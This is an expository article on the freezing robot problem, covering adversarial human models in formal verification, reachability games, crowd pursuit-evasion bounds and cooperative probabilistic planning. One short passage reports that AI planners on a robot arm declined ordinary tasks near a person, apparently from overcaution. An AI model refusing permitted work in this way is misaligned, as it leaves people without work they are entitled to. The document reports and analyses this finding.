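# The freezing robot problem and the cost of treating people as adversaries in verified systems

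## What it means for a robot to freeze, and why verifiers assume the worst about people

The freezing robot problem is a navigation failure in which a robot stays still or takes unnecessary detours when it could have moved safely among people. Suppose a robot has to carry plates across a university cafeteria at noon. Its planner, the part of its software that chooses a path, predicts where each person will go and discards every path that might meet one of them. People are crossing in all directions between the pizza bar, the soda fountain and the buffet, so there is no steady stream for the robot to join, and the predictions together cover the floor. The planner therefore discards every path, and does so again each time it runs with new observations. The robot never sets off, even though people with trays keep crossing the same floor.

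*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes such a room, the Chandler dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, where Trautman ran his trials. The standard description of the problem comes from *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010). When the surroundings become too complex, the planner judges every way ahead to be dangerous, so the robot stops where it is. The original wording, quoted in full in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024), adds the less obvious symptom that the robot may instead perform "unnecessary maneuvers" to avoid collisions.

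The older definition of freezing includes evasive movement, which can be worse than standing still. In one run in the dining hall, the robot did not account for people stepping aside, swung wide to avoid them and hit the wall. The recorded tracks show the people around it walking between one another. Freezing can also begin before a space is packed. Sun and colleagues count a driverless car that creeps across an intersection as freezing. They cite one trial in which performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot stopped completely only at 0.55. They would also include the opposite fault, merging into foot traffic too fast, which the older definition leaves out.

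### Three inputs and a yes or no

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system does what its designers require. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure as a program with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The program outputs yes or no. A no normally comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails, and some tools provide a certificate of correctness with a yes.

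For the robot with the plates, the system model would contain its motors, brakes, sensors and control software. The property might be that the robot never drives into anyone. The environment model would contain the walls, tables and people, and its human model would specify what the people may do. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes work that models the human as an adversary, as a collaborator, and as an agent whose behaviour is uncertain.

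A verifier's "yes" is a theorem about these three pieces of mathematics. Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives the example of a proof that a concurrent program can never deadlock, meaning that its parts never end up waiting for each other forever. The proof holds for every user of the program. For systems that react to their surroundings, she notes, verifiers often add an explicit specification of the environment. The proof then covers every behaviour the specification allows, but no others. If the human model excludes running in the cafeteria, the proof doesn't cover a student who runs there.

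A verifier is sound if whatever it certifies is true of the model it was given. If an engineer correctly calculates that a bridge will carry any lorry of up to 20 tonnes, the work is sound even if a 30-tonne lorry later brings the bridge down. The calculation doesn't show whether lorries that heavy use the road. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) acknowledges this limit. People differ too much, and physical systems are too uncertain, for anyone to verify a complete human-robot system, so a formal model has to state its assumptions about the human, the robot and the place where they meet.

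### Why a proof ranges over a set of behaviours

In the fields where verification has succeeded, engineers seldom know what the environment will do next. Seshia and colleagues give the examples of device drivers and cache coherence protocols, the rules that keep copies of the same data in a computer in agreement. In these fields, engineers can usually accept a nondeterministic model of the environment, which lists what may happen without giving probabilities. The list typically includes some behaviour that could never occur.

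Applied to people, the method has two advantages. First, a designer who allows the diners any movement at all needs no psychology or recordings of cafeterias. Second, a proof for a large set of behaviours also holds for any smaller set within it. Let *H* be the set of behaviours in the human model, and call a control strategy safe for *H* if the robot avoids harm under every behaviour in *H*. If *H′* is a subset of *H*, any strategy that is safe for *H* is also safe for *H′*. A proof for every physically possible movement therefore holds for hurried, distracted and malicious people, and the designer doesn't need to know which of them are in the room.

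By the same reasoning, each behaviour the designer adds to *H* can make safe strategies unsafe, but can never make an unsafe strategy safe. If *H* is large enough, there may be no safe strategies left.

This is also where the talk of adversaries comes from. In synthesis, engineers search for a strategy instead of checking one they already have. They can treat this task as a game on a graph, with the nondeterminism as the opposing player, as Tumova and colleagues explain. The opponent is a way of interpreting the words "for every" and doesn't require assuming that diners want to be hit. The strategy has to work even against the worst move in the set, which is the move an opponent would pick.

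### How strict the guarantee is, and how large the set is

A designer can decide whether a safety guarantee must hold for every behaviour in the human model separately from how much behaviour the model includes. Discussions of worst-case safety often treat these two choices as one.

Suppose a robot needs three seconds to pass through a doorway, and a person stands six metres from it. If the model assumes that people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, the person can cover only 4.5 metres before the robot is through, so the verifier returns a yes. If the model also lets people run at six metres per second, the person can reach the doorway after one second, so the verifier returns a no, with that sprint as the counterexample. Both answers are sound, and they differ only because the second model allows a larger set of human motions, since the safety requirement is equally strict in both cases.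 If the sprint is then given a probability of one in a million, and the requirement is only that a collision be less likely than one in a hundred thousand, the verifier returns a yes for the larger set too, because the requirement is weaker.

Worst-case treatment requires the guarantee to hold for every behaviour in the human model, however unlikely, but it does not specify how broad the model must be. At one extreme, the model is an unrestricted adversary that can make any movement a person or a car is physically capable of. A bounded human model excludes some of those movements because a traffic rule forbids them, because they do not appear in recorded data, or because the robot infers from what it has seen that this person will not make them.

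Tumova and colleagues show why the size of the disturbance set matters, using a case without people, an underwater vehicle in a current. The vehicle has a guarantee if there is a control input *u* such that, for every disturbance *d* in a set *D*, the resulting path meets the specification. Designers rarely know *D* precisely. If they make it too large, there may be no feasible plan, and if they make it too small, the vehicle may fail catastrophically. Their method instead computes the largest set of disturbances under which the vehicle can still carry out its task, so that operators can decide whether to launch in the day's conditions. This is sensible for a current, which does not react to the vehicle, but people do step aside for a robot.

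### Overconservatism and progress

Overconservatism means rejecting actions that would have been safe. A pedestrian is overconservative if they won't cross the street while any car is in sight, even one four hundred metres away. An overconservative verifier can still be sound, since a verifier that rejected every action would never certify an unsafe one as safe. Trautman calls freezing suboptimal because a feasible path typically exists.

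Engineers who check a design against too many possible behaviours get false alarms. Seshia and colleagues expect that, for a driverless car in rush-hour traffic, an overly long list of behaviours would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice. Each report would describe an accident that could happen only if someone behaved as nobody does. When a robot's planner runs the same check, there is no engineer to dismiss these reports, so each false alarm removes a path, and enough of them leave the robot standing still.

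A robot that stands still can satisfy a specification that covers only safety. Designers therefore need to add a progress requirement, that the robot must eventually reach its goal. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, has separate operators for "always" and "eventually". The full specification for the robot with the plates uses both, requiring it always to avoid driving into people and eventually to reach the far side. These two requirements can conflict. Tumova and colleagues describe controllers that solve for both at every moment, with one constraint to keep the robot within a safe set and another to bring it closer to its goal, and they warn that there may be no movement that satisfies both.

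A robot can also stay safe but make no progress for reasons unrelated to adversarial models. *LEASH* (2026), a paper on safety for robots that take their plans from general-purpose AI models, reports on two tasks assigned to a physical robot arm with a person present. In single runs, all but one of the AI planners declined both tasks without moving the arm. The paper tentatively suggests that the models' built-in safety rules make them overcautious near people.

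The fact that a robot is motionless is therefore little evidence of why it stopped. Even when a formal search for a strategy has failed, Tumova and colleagues list several possible reasons: the specification may be impossible to meet, the assumptions may be too conservative, or the search method may be unable to find a strategy that exists. Assuming a smaller set of human behaviours would clearly fix the problem only if the assumptions were too conservative.

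### Two causes, and the claim under test

The original freezing robots did not model people as adversaries. Trautman and Krause wrote about people "with uncertain trajectories", and the planners in Trautman's analysis give each person a probability distribution over future paths, then look for the route with the lowest expected cost, which includes the route's length and a penalty for collisions. The route does not have to be safe against every possible movement. These planners still froze, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the finding that even perfect forecasts of each individual would not prevent freezing if the planner has no model of how people and robots cooperate.

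A robot can freeze because its human model is so wide that no plan is safe against everything in it, or because its prediction, even a very accurate one, ignores how people react to the robot. These causes need different repairs. Limiting the human model to ordinary walking rules out the sprinter at the door, but the robot may still find no safe path past a group walking shoulder to shoulder, even though the group would have parted to let it through.

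The distinction bears on a claim about robots with formal guarantees, and about the more ambitious proposals for AI systems that come with a proof of safety. In its strong form, the claim is that a guarantee is sound only if it models people as unrestricted adversaries. The argument for this is that people can run, turn back or step off a kerb without warning, and a model that leaves out something a person can do may leave out the movement that leads to a collision. However, according to *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021), ensuring safety against an adversarial human would be impossible or would at least degrade performance significantly. A robot car, for instance, would have to keep a very large distance from any driver who might be trying to hit it.

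The weak form of the claim requires only that the guarantee hold for every behaviour in a stated set, including the unlikely ones. Designers still cannot ignore a sprint just because its odds are one in a million, but they can use a bounded human model if they state what it leaves out.

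## Mathematical analysis: when people may do anything, no plan is safe

If a human model allows every physically possible movement, engineers can use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis to work out exactly when a robot can still guarantee safety. The analysis treats an encounter as a game between a robot trying to avoid a collision and a person trying to cause one. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a predominant approach for safety monitors, which let a planner steer the robot until a collision is imminent and then take over the controls. A robot can often win this game against one person, but it may have no winning move against several people at once.

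### The collision-avoidance game

The joint state, *x*, records where the robot and the person are and how each is moving. At every moment the robot applies a control *u*, such as an acceleration and a steering angle, and the person applies a control *d*, which can be any movement in the human model. The letter *d* stands for "disturbance", as it did for the current acting on the underwater vehicle. The equations of motion, *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*), give the rate at which the state changes under these two controls.

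A distance function, *ℓ*(*x*), measures the gap between the two bodies. It is positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) studied two cars and used the distance between the rectangles that enclose them.

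The score of an encounter is the smallest value that *ℓ* reaches before a time limit. Only the closest approach counts, since a car that clips another and drives on has still collided. The value *V*(*x*) is the score when the robot makes its best moves from state *x* and the person makes the moves that are worst for the robot.

If *V* is positive, then for every strategy the person might use, the robot has a response that avoids a collision. If *V* is negative, the person has a strategy that leads to a collision whatever the robot does. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) derives both statements directly from the definition of *V*. Analysts also treat the borderline case, *V* = 0, as unsafe, so the unsafe set contains every state with *V* ≤ 0.

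A computer finds *V* by working backwards from the time limit. When no time is left, *V* is simply the current distance. For each short step before that, the computer applies one rule:

*V* now = the smaller of *ℓ*(*x*) and (max over *u*, min over *d*, of *V* one step later)

The bracket holds the best margin the robot can secure for the rest of the encounter, given that the person will reply with the most harmful move. The computer keeps the current distance instead if that is smaller, because a later escape doesn't undo a collision. As the steps become infinitely short, the rule turns into a differential equation, and the part of it that describes the contest between the players is the Hamiltonian:

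Hamiltonian = max over *u*, min over *d*, of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)

The gradient ∇*V* shows how much the safety margin changes with each small change in the state. Multiplying it by *f* gives the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks under one pair of controls. The minimum selects the human control that does the most damage, and the maximum selects the robot control that best limits that damage. The result is the best rate of change in the margin that the robot can guarantee at that instant.

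The person has a slight advantage in this game. Paudel and Borquez (2026) explain in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* that the adversary can react to the robot's current action, but not its future ones. Real people need time to react, so this assumption makes the guarantee more conservative.

In a simple example, a robot and a person are three metres apart in a corridor. The robot can back away at up to 1 metre per second, and the person can walk at up to 1.4. The person's worst move is to walk straight at the robot, and the robot's best move is to retreat at full speed, so the Hamiltonian is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 metres per second. Over five seconds the gap shrinks to one metre, so *V* = 1 and the state is safe. With a time limit of ten seconds, the same state is unsafe, because the person can reach the robot after 7.5 seconds. If the robot could also move at 1.4 metres per second, the Hamiltonian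 would be zero, and the person would never catch it in an endless corridor.

### One hostile driver

Leung and colleagues rely on the same kind of parity, assuming that the human-driven car has no more power, grip or top speed than the robot car. Under this assumption, the human can never catch the robot if the two cars start far enough apart, and the unsafe set stops growing as the time limit gets longer. If the human's car is faster, the unsafe set may grow without limit, and the guarantee holds only for the computed period.

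The resulting unsafe set matches what a careful driver would expect. If the robot car is faster, the area close behind the human's car is unsafe, because the human might brake suddenly. If the human's car is faster, the area in front of it is unsafe, because the robot may not be able to get out of the way in time.

However, a controller that treats even one driver as an adversary intervenes too readily. Leung and colleagues tested their controller on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with a virtual car, which a person drove with a joystick. With the cars side by side at about 8 metres per second, *V* was only around half a metre. The safety controller intervened when *V* fell to 0.05. In one simulation, the robot car swerved because the human's car was slightly towards the robot's side of its own lane. A safety buffer of more than half a metre would have prevented the lane swap even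 with a considerate driver.

These swerves can be violent because the best control in such a game is typically extreme, such as full braking or full steering. When Leung and colleagues let the game's best control override the planner completely, the robot car swung well outside its lane. The car drove more smoothly when they allowed any control that kept *V* from falling and chose the one closest to the planner's output.

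Their trials also show how a guarantee can fail when the model is wrong. In theory, *V* should never have dropped below zero, but it did in every experiment, sometimes to −0.3, which means 30 centimetres of overlap between the cars under worst-case play. The model assumed that the robot could turn its wheels instantly, but the real car needed about two seconds to go from one steering limit to the other. The controller still avoided collisions, because a negative *V* means only that a perfect adversary could have forced a crash, and the person with the joystick was merely careless.

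### Why forward reachable sets are usually more conservative

Many planners compute the human's forward reachable set, which contains every position the person or car could occupy by a given time, and accept only paths that stay outside it. This is simpler than solving a game because the calculation leaves out how the robot could respond.

When a robot car and a human-driven car travel side by side on a motorway, the human's car could be almost anywhere across both lanes ahead within a few seconds, so a planner that avoids the forward set rejects the plan of carrying on. But if the human swerves, the robot can swerve or brake in response. The game accounts for this response, so its unsafe set excludes many states that the forward calculation would rule out. Tian and colleagues describe the game as generally less conservative, but add that it still flags many safe states as unsafe.

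Engineers can reduce the problem by predicting only a short time ahead and recomputing often. According to Leung and colleagues, this works well in some settings but is hard to extend to close interactions, where a car may need to nudge towards another to signal a merge. The robot can also get into trouble that begins just after its short forecast ends.

The names for these sets are easy to confuse. In the terminology of *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, the unsafe set is a backward reachable tube, because it includes states from which a collision could happen at any moment up to the time limit. A backward reachable set, strictly speaking, includes only states from which a collision could happen at the final moment.

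### How quickly a crowd covers the floor

The forward calculation gives a quick estimate for a crowd. Suppose people stand on a square grid with 0.55 people per square metre, the density at which one robot in the trials mentioned earlier stopped completely. Each person then has 1.82 square metres of floor, and neighbours stand 1.35 metres apart. The centres of the squares are the points farthest from anyone, 0.95 metres from the nearest four people.

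If people can walk in any direction at 1.4 metres per second, each person's reachable set is a disc whose radius grows by 1.4 metres every second. The discs meet at the centres of the squares after 0.95 / 1.4 ≈ 0.7 seconds. From then on they cover the whole floor, so every path lasting longer than 0.7 seconds runs through a place where somebody could be.

This figure treats the people and the robot as points. If each has a radius of 25 centimetres, contact becomes possible everywhere after about 0.3 seconds. Running shortens the time further. A thinner crowd increases it only a little, because the time depends on the square root of the density: at 0.2 people per square metre, the discs of walking people still cover the floor after 1.1 seconds. Real crowds are less regular than a grid and leave some larger gaps, which take longer to cover.

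### Whether the robot could dodge

Full coverage doesn't prove that the robot has lost, because the discs don't account for its reactions. A nimble robot might slip through a gap that opens as people move towards the place it has just left. Ruling this out requires solving the game with several opponents.

Mathematicians have studied such chases since at least the 1930s, when Rado asked how a lion should hunt a man who runs equally fast in a closed arena. The version closest to a crowd has many pursuers in open space. *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas* (Bopardikar and Suri, 2011) cites a known result for players who take turns to move and have equal top speeds. The pursuers can catch the evader if and only if it is inside their convex hull, the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them all. An evader outside the hull can run away from everyone,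 but one inside it moves towards at least one pursuer whichever way it runs.

The same reasoning gives a time limit for the crowd on the grid. The robot starts at the centre of a square, 0.95 metres from each of four people, and everyone, including the robot, can move at up to 1.4 metres per second. Each person copies the robot's sideways movements to keep it in the same direction from them, and uses the rest of their speed to approach it.

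If the robot heads straight for one person, the distance between them shrinks by 2.8 metres per second. If it heads for the gap between two people, both distances shrink, and their sum falls by at least 2.8 metres per second. The people behind it keep pace. The four distances add up to 3.8 metres at the start, so at least one reaches zero within 1.4 seconds, however the robot moves. A slower robot would have no more time. For any time limit of 1.4 seconds or longer, *V* ≤ 0, and no control strategy is safe.

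This calculation assumes that people can match the robot's movements instantly, but they can trap a slower robot without such quick reactions. *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (Patra, Surve and colleagues, 2026) proves that three or more pursuers who start around a slower evader can keep it enclosed and catch it in a finite time, and gives an upper limit for that time. The pursuers need to know where everyone is, but not where the evader is heading. When it reaches the line between two neighbouring pursuers, those two move outwards fast enough to keep it inside. A delivery robot slower than walking pace would be in the evader's position once three people stood around it.

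Walls make the robot's position worse. Bopardikar and Suri show that in an empty convex room, one pursuer of equal speed can catch the evader if they take turns moving. If they move continuously, the evader can avoid capture forever, as Besicovitch proved, but the pursuer can still get arbitrarily close, and would therefore touch a robot with a body. Such a chase may last a long time, so a safety monitor that checks only two seconds ahead could still find a safe control against one determined diner, but it would find none for the robot between four people on the grid.

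### Standing still is not safe either

Stopping does not make the robot safe, because the discs that cover the floor also cover the spot where it is standing. In the middle of the square, the four people can reach a stationary robot in 0.7 seconds, half the limit for one that keeps dodging. In the corridor, the person reaches a stationary robot after about two seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds if it retreats.

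In such a crowd, therefore, no robot can be guaranteed to meet a specification that forbids all contact with people, whether it moves or not. Stopping counts as safe only if the specification excuses contact with a robot that has already stopped, as the specifications behind some safety theorems do. Engineers then don't have to prove that nobody will touch the stopped robot, but an adversary could still walk into it.

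The earlier remark that a motionless robot can satisfy a safety specification thus holds only if people won't walk into the robot or if such contact doesn't count as a violation. A planner that brakes when it finds no safe path is using a fallback that its designers chose. Unless one of these conditions holds, the analysis has certified neither the stop nor the paths as safe.

Leung and colleagues recognise that guaranteeing absolute safety may be impossible in many common situations once several other parties can act unpredictably. In the earlier conference version of their work, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), they had already written that such a guarantee "may not be realistic" on a crowded road. They suggest that when safety can't be guaranteed, the robot should minimise harm. If engineers replaced the distance function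 in the same game with a measure of collision severity, the robot would choose a slow impact or a glancing blow over a fast, direct one.

### A car between two adversaries

The standard method cannot solve the game for a real crowd, because it stores *V* for a grid of possible states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. Leung and colleagues needed seven quantities for two cars, and they note that the computation becomes notoriously demanding beyond five. Twenty people would require forty numbers for their positions alone. Paudel and Borquez use neural networks to approximate *V* for larger systems. Another way to avoid the large grid is to check the robot against one other party at a time, as *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) does for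 cars.

Checking the robot against one person at a time can miss a danger that comes from two people at once. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) give an example in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, a short report on work in progress. A driverless car travels in a single lane between two human-driven cars and must not hit either. The model has no steering, so the car can only accelerate or brake.

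Let *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ be the accelerations of the leading, middle and following cars. The gap in front of the middle car changes with acceleration *u*₁ − *u*₂, and the gap behind it with acceleration *u*₂ − *u*₃. If *S* is the sum of the two gaps, then

*S*″ = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) + (*u*₂ − *u*₃) = *u*₁ − *u*₃

The middle car's acceleration cancels out of the sum of the two gaps, so it can widen one gap only by narrowing the other.

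Bahati and colleagues let the human drivers choose any acceleration between −1.5 and 1.5, and gave the driverless car a wider range, from −2 to 2. In the worst case, the leader brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared while the follower accelerates at the same rate, so *S*″ = −3. Suppose all three cars start at the same speed and the gaps add up to 60 metres. After *t* seconds, the total is 60 − 1.5*t*², which reaches zero after √40 ≈ 6.3 seconds. The middle car must hit one of the others by then. The leader loses about 9.5 metres per second in that time, so the example works at any starting speed above roughly 34 kilometres per hour.

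Larger gaps only delay the crash. With gaps totalling 120 metres, the cars meet after 8.9 seconds. Better brakes or a stronger engine in the middle car would make no difference, because *u*₂ does not appear in the equation.

The middle car could avoid a collision with either driver alone, given a large enough gap. If only the leader is hostile, the driverless car can brake at 2 metres per second squared while the leader brakes at 1.5, so its closing speed falls by 0.5 metres per second every second. If it is approaching at 5 metres per second, it needs ten seconds and 25 metres to stop gaining on the leader, so any longer gap is safe. If only the follower is hostile, the same reasoning applies in reverse, and the car can accelerate. Separate checks for each driver could therefore both pass, even though the car cannot brake and accelerate at once.

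With the leading car as the only adversary, Bahati and colleagues computed a set of states in which the driverless car could guarantee its safety. When they added a second adversary behind the driverless car, this set was empty.

They then replaced the hostile follower with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula from traffic research that describes how people follow the car in front. It sets the following car's acceleration to

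*a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

where *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the driver's speed, *v*₀ the speed they would like to reach, *s* the actual gap and *s*\* the gap they want. The desired gap grows with the driver's speed and reaction time, and it also grows if they are catching up with the car in front. On an open road the last term is close to zero, and the driver speeds up towards *v*₀. When the gap becomes shorter than they want, the last term takes over and they brake.

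Suppose, for example, that the follower is driving at 20 metres per second, wants to drive at 30, has a reaction time of one second and can accelerate at up to 1.5 metres per second squared. If the car in front is travelling at the same speed, the desired gap is 20 metres. At an actual gap of 40 metres, the formula gives an acceleration of about 0.8. At 20 metres the driver brakes gently, at 0.3, and at 15 metres they brake at about 1.5. Unlike the hostile follower, a driver who obeys this formula does not keep accelerating into the car ahead.

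With this follower, the safe set was no longer empty. The follower was still not fully predictable, because Bahati and colleagues let the adversary choose the worst reaction time from a given range. They also kept the leading driver as hostile as before. The guarantee was just as strict, but the model allowed fewer human behaviors.

The authors warn that a model of this kind is an approximation and will sometimes fail to match what people do. How well it works depends heavily on the driver and the circumstances. For example, a follower who is looking at a phone may not brake as the gap closes. The report also contains no recordings of real drivers, so the result shows that a modest restriction can restore a guarantee in principle, but not that real drivers behave as the restriction assumes.

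### What an empty safe set proves

If the safe set is empty, no controller can guarantee safety under the stated assumptions. A faster computer or a better planner would not change this. Better sensors wouldn't help either, because the standard game already assumes that the robot knows exactly where everyone is. When Paudel and Borquez drop that assumption, they have to enlarge the unsafe set to allow for errors in the robot's estimates.

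The result depends on those assumptions. If the middle car could change lanes, the cancellation in the three-car equation would no longer be enough to prove the result, because the car could leave the space between the other two.

The calculation contains no probabilities, so it also can't show how often people behave in the way it assumes. A leader and a follower who deliberately crush the car between them count as much as two ordinary commuters.

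Recordings of ordinary driving suggest that the difference can be large. Tian and colleagues took 15 two-car encounters at a roundabout without traffic controls, all of which had ended safely, and replayed them with one car treated as the driverless car. In all 15, the human-driven car entered the unsafe set for an unrestricted adversary. In one replay, the safety controller halted the driverless car although the other driver was already giving way and stopped six metres away.

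This sample is small and comes from one kind of junction. Since it contains only safe encounters, it can't be used to estimate how common dangerous driving is. It shows that people can pass through the unsafe set without an accident. They accept positions in which the other driver could force a crash because they expect the other driver not to. A driverless car that refuses every such position would have had its controls overridden in all 15 encounters.

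## Why probabilistic predictions can freeze a robot too

The planners that Trautman and Krause criticised in 2010 froze even though they weighted people's possible movements by probability, so an unlikely sprint counted for little. Trautman later explained why in full. When a planner forecasts each person's movement separately, the forecasts spread until they cover the floor. Even forecasts that don't spread ignore the fact that people make room for a robot.

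### How a forecast spreads

A common forecasting tool is the Kalman filter, which estimates a person's position and velocity and keeps a covariance, Σ, that measures how uncertain the estimate is. To look ahead, the filter moves the person forward at a constant velocity and updates the covariance at each step:

Σ next = *A* Σ *A*ᵀ + *F W F*ᵀ

The matrix *A* advances position and velocity by one step, so an error in velocity becomes a growing error in position. *W* is the covariance of the person's random accelerations, and *F* converts these accelerations into changes in position and velocity. A new observation would shrink Σ, but the forecast has no new observations, so Σ grows with every step.

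Suppose the robot's estimate of a person's speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second in each direction. Even without random accelerations, the standard deviation of the person's position is 1.2 metres after four seconds. A circle that contains the person with 95% probability then covers 27 square metres, which is more than the robot's whole working area of 20 square metres in the Caltech dining hall.

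A wide forecast erases the gaps between people by spreading the risk of collision so that no spot is especially dangerous. Suppose a crowd has 0.55 people per square metre, and the forecasts have spread so far that each person is equally likely to be anywhere. If the robot and the people each have a radius of 25 centimetres, they touch when their centres are within 50 centimetres of each other. A circle with a 50-centimetre radius contains 0.43 people on average and has about a 35% chance of containing at least one. Since that chance is the same everywhere, the planner has no reason to prefer one route to another. With a risk limit of 1%, it would reject every spot unless the crowd was thinner than one person per 78 square metres.

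Engineers have tried to keep forecasts narrow. Most crowd planners already use receding horizon control, in which they plan several seconds ahead, carry out the first step, observe again and replan. Because new observations keep arriving, some researchers held each person's predicted uncertainty at the level of sensor noise. Others built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Trautman accepts that such methods work in sparse crowds but argues that they can't work in general.

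### Perfect forecasts of people who ignore the robot

To show this, Trautman supposes that the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk. The cost of a robot path is then its length plus penalties for hitting people whose paths are fixed. Each additional person in the same area only takes up more floor space, so the cost of the best path rises as the crowd grows, and in his proof it rises without limit. Uncertainty can't lower this cost on average, because a planner that knows the future could always choose the path it would have taken without that knowledge.

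The proof concerns a limit that no real crowd reaches, because only so many people can fit in a fixed area. An extra person raises the cost only by obstructing the best route, and Trautman doesn't derive the density at which the last good route disappears.

A rough estimate assumes that people walk towards the robot in a square grid, and that they and the robot are all 50 centimetres wide. The robot then fits between neighbours whose centres are at least a metre apart, so it can pass at densities up to one person per square metre. If it must also keep 30 centimetres away from everyone, the centres must be at least 1.6 metres apart, and the limit falls to 0.39 people per square metre. At a density of 0.55, a robot with perfect forecasts could still pass between two people with about 17 centimetres to spare on each side. Better forecasts would therefore help considerably in a moderately dense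 crowd, unless the robot had to keep a generous distance from people.

The arrangement of people can matter more than their density. Trautman's example is a group walking shoulder to shoulder. Suppose four people walk abreast down a corridor three metres wide and 20 metres long, a density of only 0.07 people per square metre. Their bodies take up two metres of the width. The remaining metre is split into five gaps, none wider than 25 centimetres, so the robot has to retreat. If the four closed up, the same metre would form a single gap twice as wide as the robot.

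The "perfect" forecast for that corridor is accurate only if the robot isn't there, because the group parts when it is. A forecast that included how the four people would react to the robot would contain the gap. The argument therefore shows that a robot can't rely on predictions that leave out its own influence, but it doesn't support the broader claim in Trautman's abstract that individual prediction has "little to do" with freezing.

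Trautman's first test used recordings of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, he gave the planner the start and destination of one recorded pedestrian and had it find a way through the others. A planner that forecast each person separately took routes about 6% longer than the pedestrian's on average, and 13% longer at worst. His cooperative planner's routes were about 2% shorter than the pedestrian's. The separate forecasts caused detours in this crowd but did not bring the robot close to a standstill. The test also can't show that perfect prediction fails, because the recorded people had already made room for the pedestrian whose place the robot took, and a perfect forecast would have included that room.

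### Forecasting the robot and the people together

Trautman and Krause proposed a remedy called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process here is a probability distribution over whole paths, with an average path and a covariance that describes how far and how smoothly the person may stray from it. Trautman fitted these distributions to recordings of people walking. If the robot knows where someone is heading, it treats the destination as an observation at the end of the path.

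The method multiplies the separate distributions together with an interaction factor:

*p*(*f*ᵣ, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ | *z*) = (1/*Z*) · *ψ* · *p*(*f*ᵣ | *z*ᵣ) · *p*(*f*₁ | *z*₁) ⋯ *p*(*f*ₙ | *z*ₙ)

Here *f*ᵣ is the robot's path, and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the paths of the *n* people. The observations so far are *z*, with *z*₁ standing for those of the first person and *z*ᵣ for those of the robot. *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction factor *ψ* contains one term for every pair of walkers at every future moment:

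1 − *α* exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two walkers, the constant *h* sets how far apart they prefer to stay, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they prefer it. (Trautman squares *d* in his plot of the term, as here, but not in his main formula.) With *α* = 0.99, the term is 0.01 when the two walkers are at the same point and close to 1 when they are far apart, so any combination of paths that includes a near-collision becomes improbable.

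The robot plans by forecasting its own path as if it were another member of the crowd. It looks for the most probable combination of everyone's paths, takes the first step of its own, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

A robot and a person approach a doorway 1.6 metres wide from opposite sides. Each is 50 centimetres wide and prefers to go through the middle. If the robot predicts that the person will do so, it has 55 centimetres left on either side, five more than its own width, so it waits.

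This example applies the joint forecast only at the moment the walkers pass, with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres for each walker's sideways position, *h* = 50 centimetres and *α* = 0.99. If both keep to the middle, the relative probability is 0.01. It reaches its maximum, 0.39, if each moves 37 centimetres aside in opposite directions. If only the robot moves aside, by 74 centimetres, the relative probability is 0.22, because one detour of 74 centimetres is much less likely than two of 37. The robot therefore plans to move 37 centimetres to one side and go through, leaving 24 centimetres between itself and the person and 18 between itself and the door frame.

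A robot can also freeze because its computer fails to find the cooperative solution, and finding the best combination of paths is harder in a crowd. Trautman drew random paths for everyone and weighted each combination by *ψ*, but combinations in which everyone makes room are rare in such samples. Trautman and Patel (2020) found this in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* when they replayed 181 short walks from a dense part of the Zurich recordings. A planner that drew 100,000 combinations at each step took routes more than 25% longer than the pedestrian's in 62% of runs. With a more careful search for the best combination under a similar cooperative model, this happened in 1% of runs.

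### Room that nobody makes

If the person in the doorway keeps to the middle, the robot's plan leads to a collision. The robot would be 37 centimetres off-centre, and the two bodies would overlap by 13 centimetres. The interaction factor makes a collision improbable in the forecast, but it does not constrain what the person actually does.

Trautman's answer is that observations eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation. Suppose the robot sees the person hold their course, and the standard deviation of the person's position shrinks from 50 centimetres to 10. The joint forecast is now that the person will move aside by two centimetres and the robot by 57. That would put the robot's outer edge 82 centimetres from the middle of the doorway, which extends only 80 centimetres to each side, so the robot has to wait. Whether it finds this out in time depends on its distance from the person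 and its brakes, which the formula doesn't include.

Trautman rejected a more aggressive design, in which the robot chooses a path and predicts that everyone else will give way, because the robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The joint forecast is milder because it divides the avoiding between the two sides, but it does so in proportion to their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). In the doorway, it would assign 80% of the avoiding to a person with a standard deviation of one metre. A large variance might mean that the person is willing to change course, but it might also mean that the robot can't predict where they are going, in which case it relies on them to move aside because of its own uncertainty.

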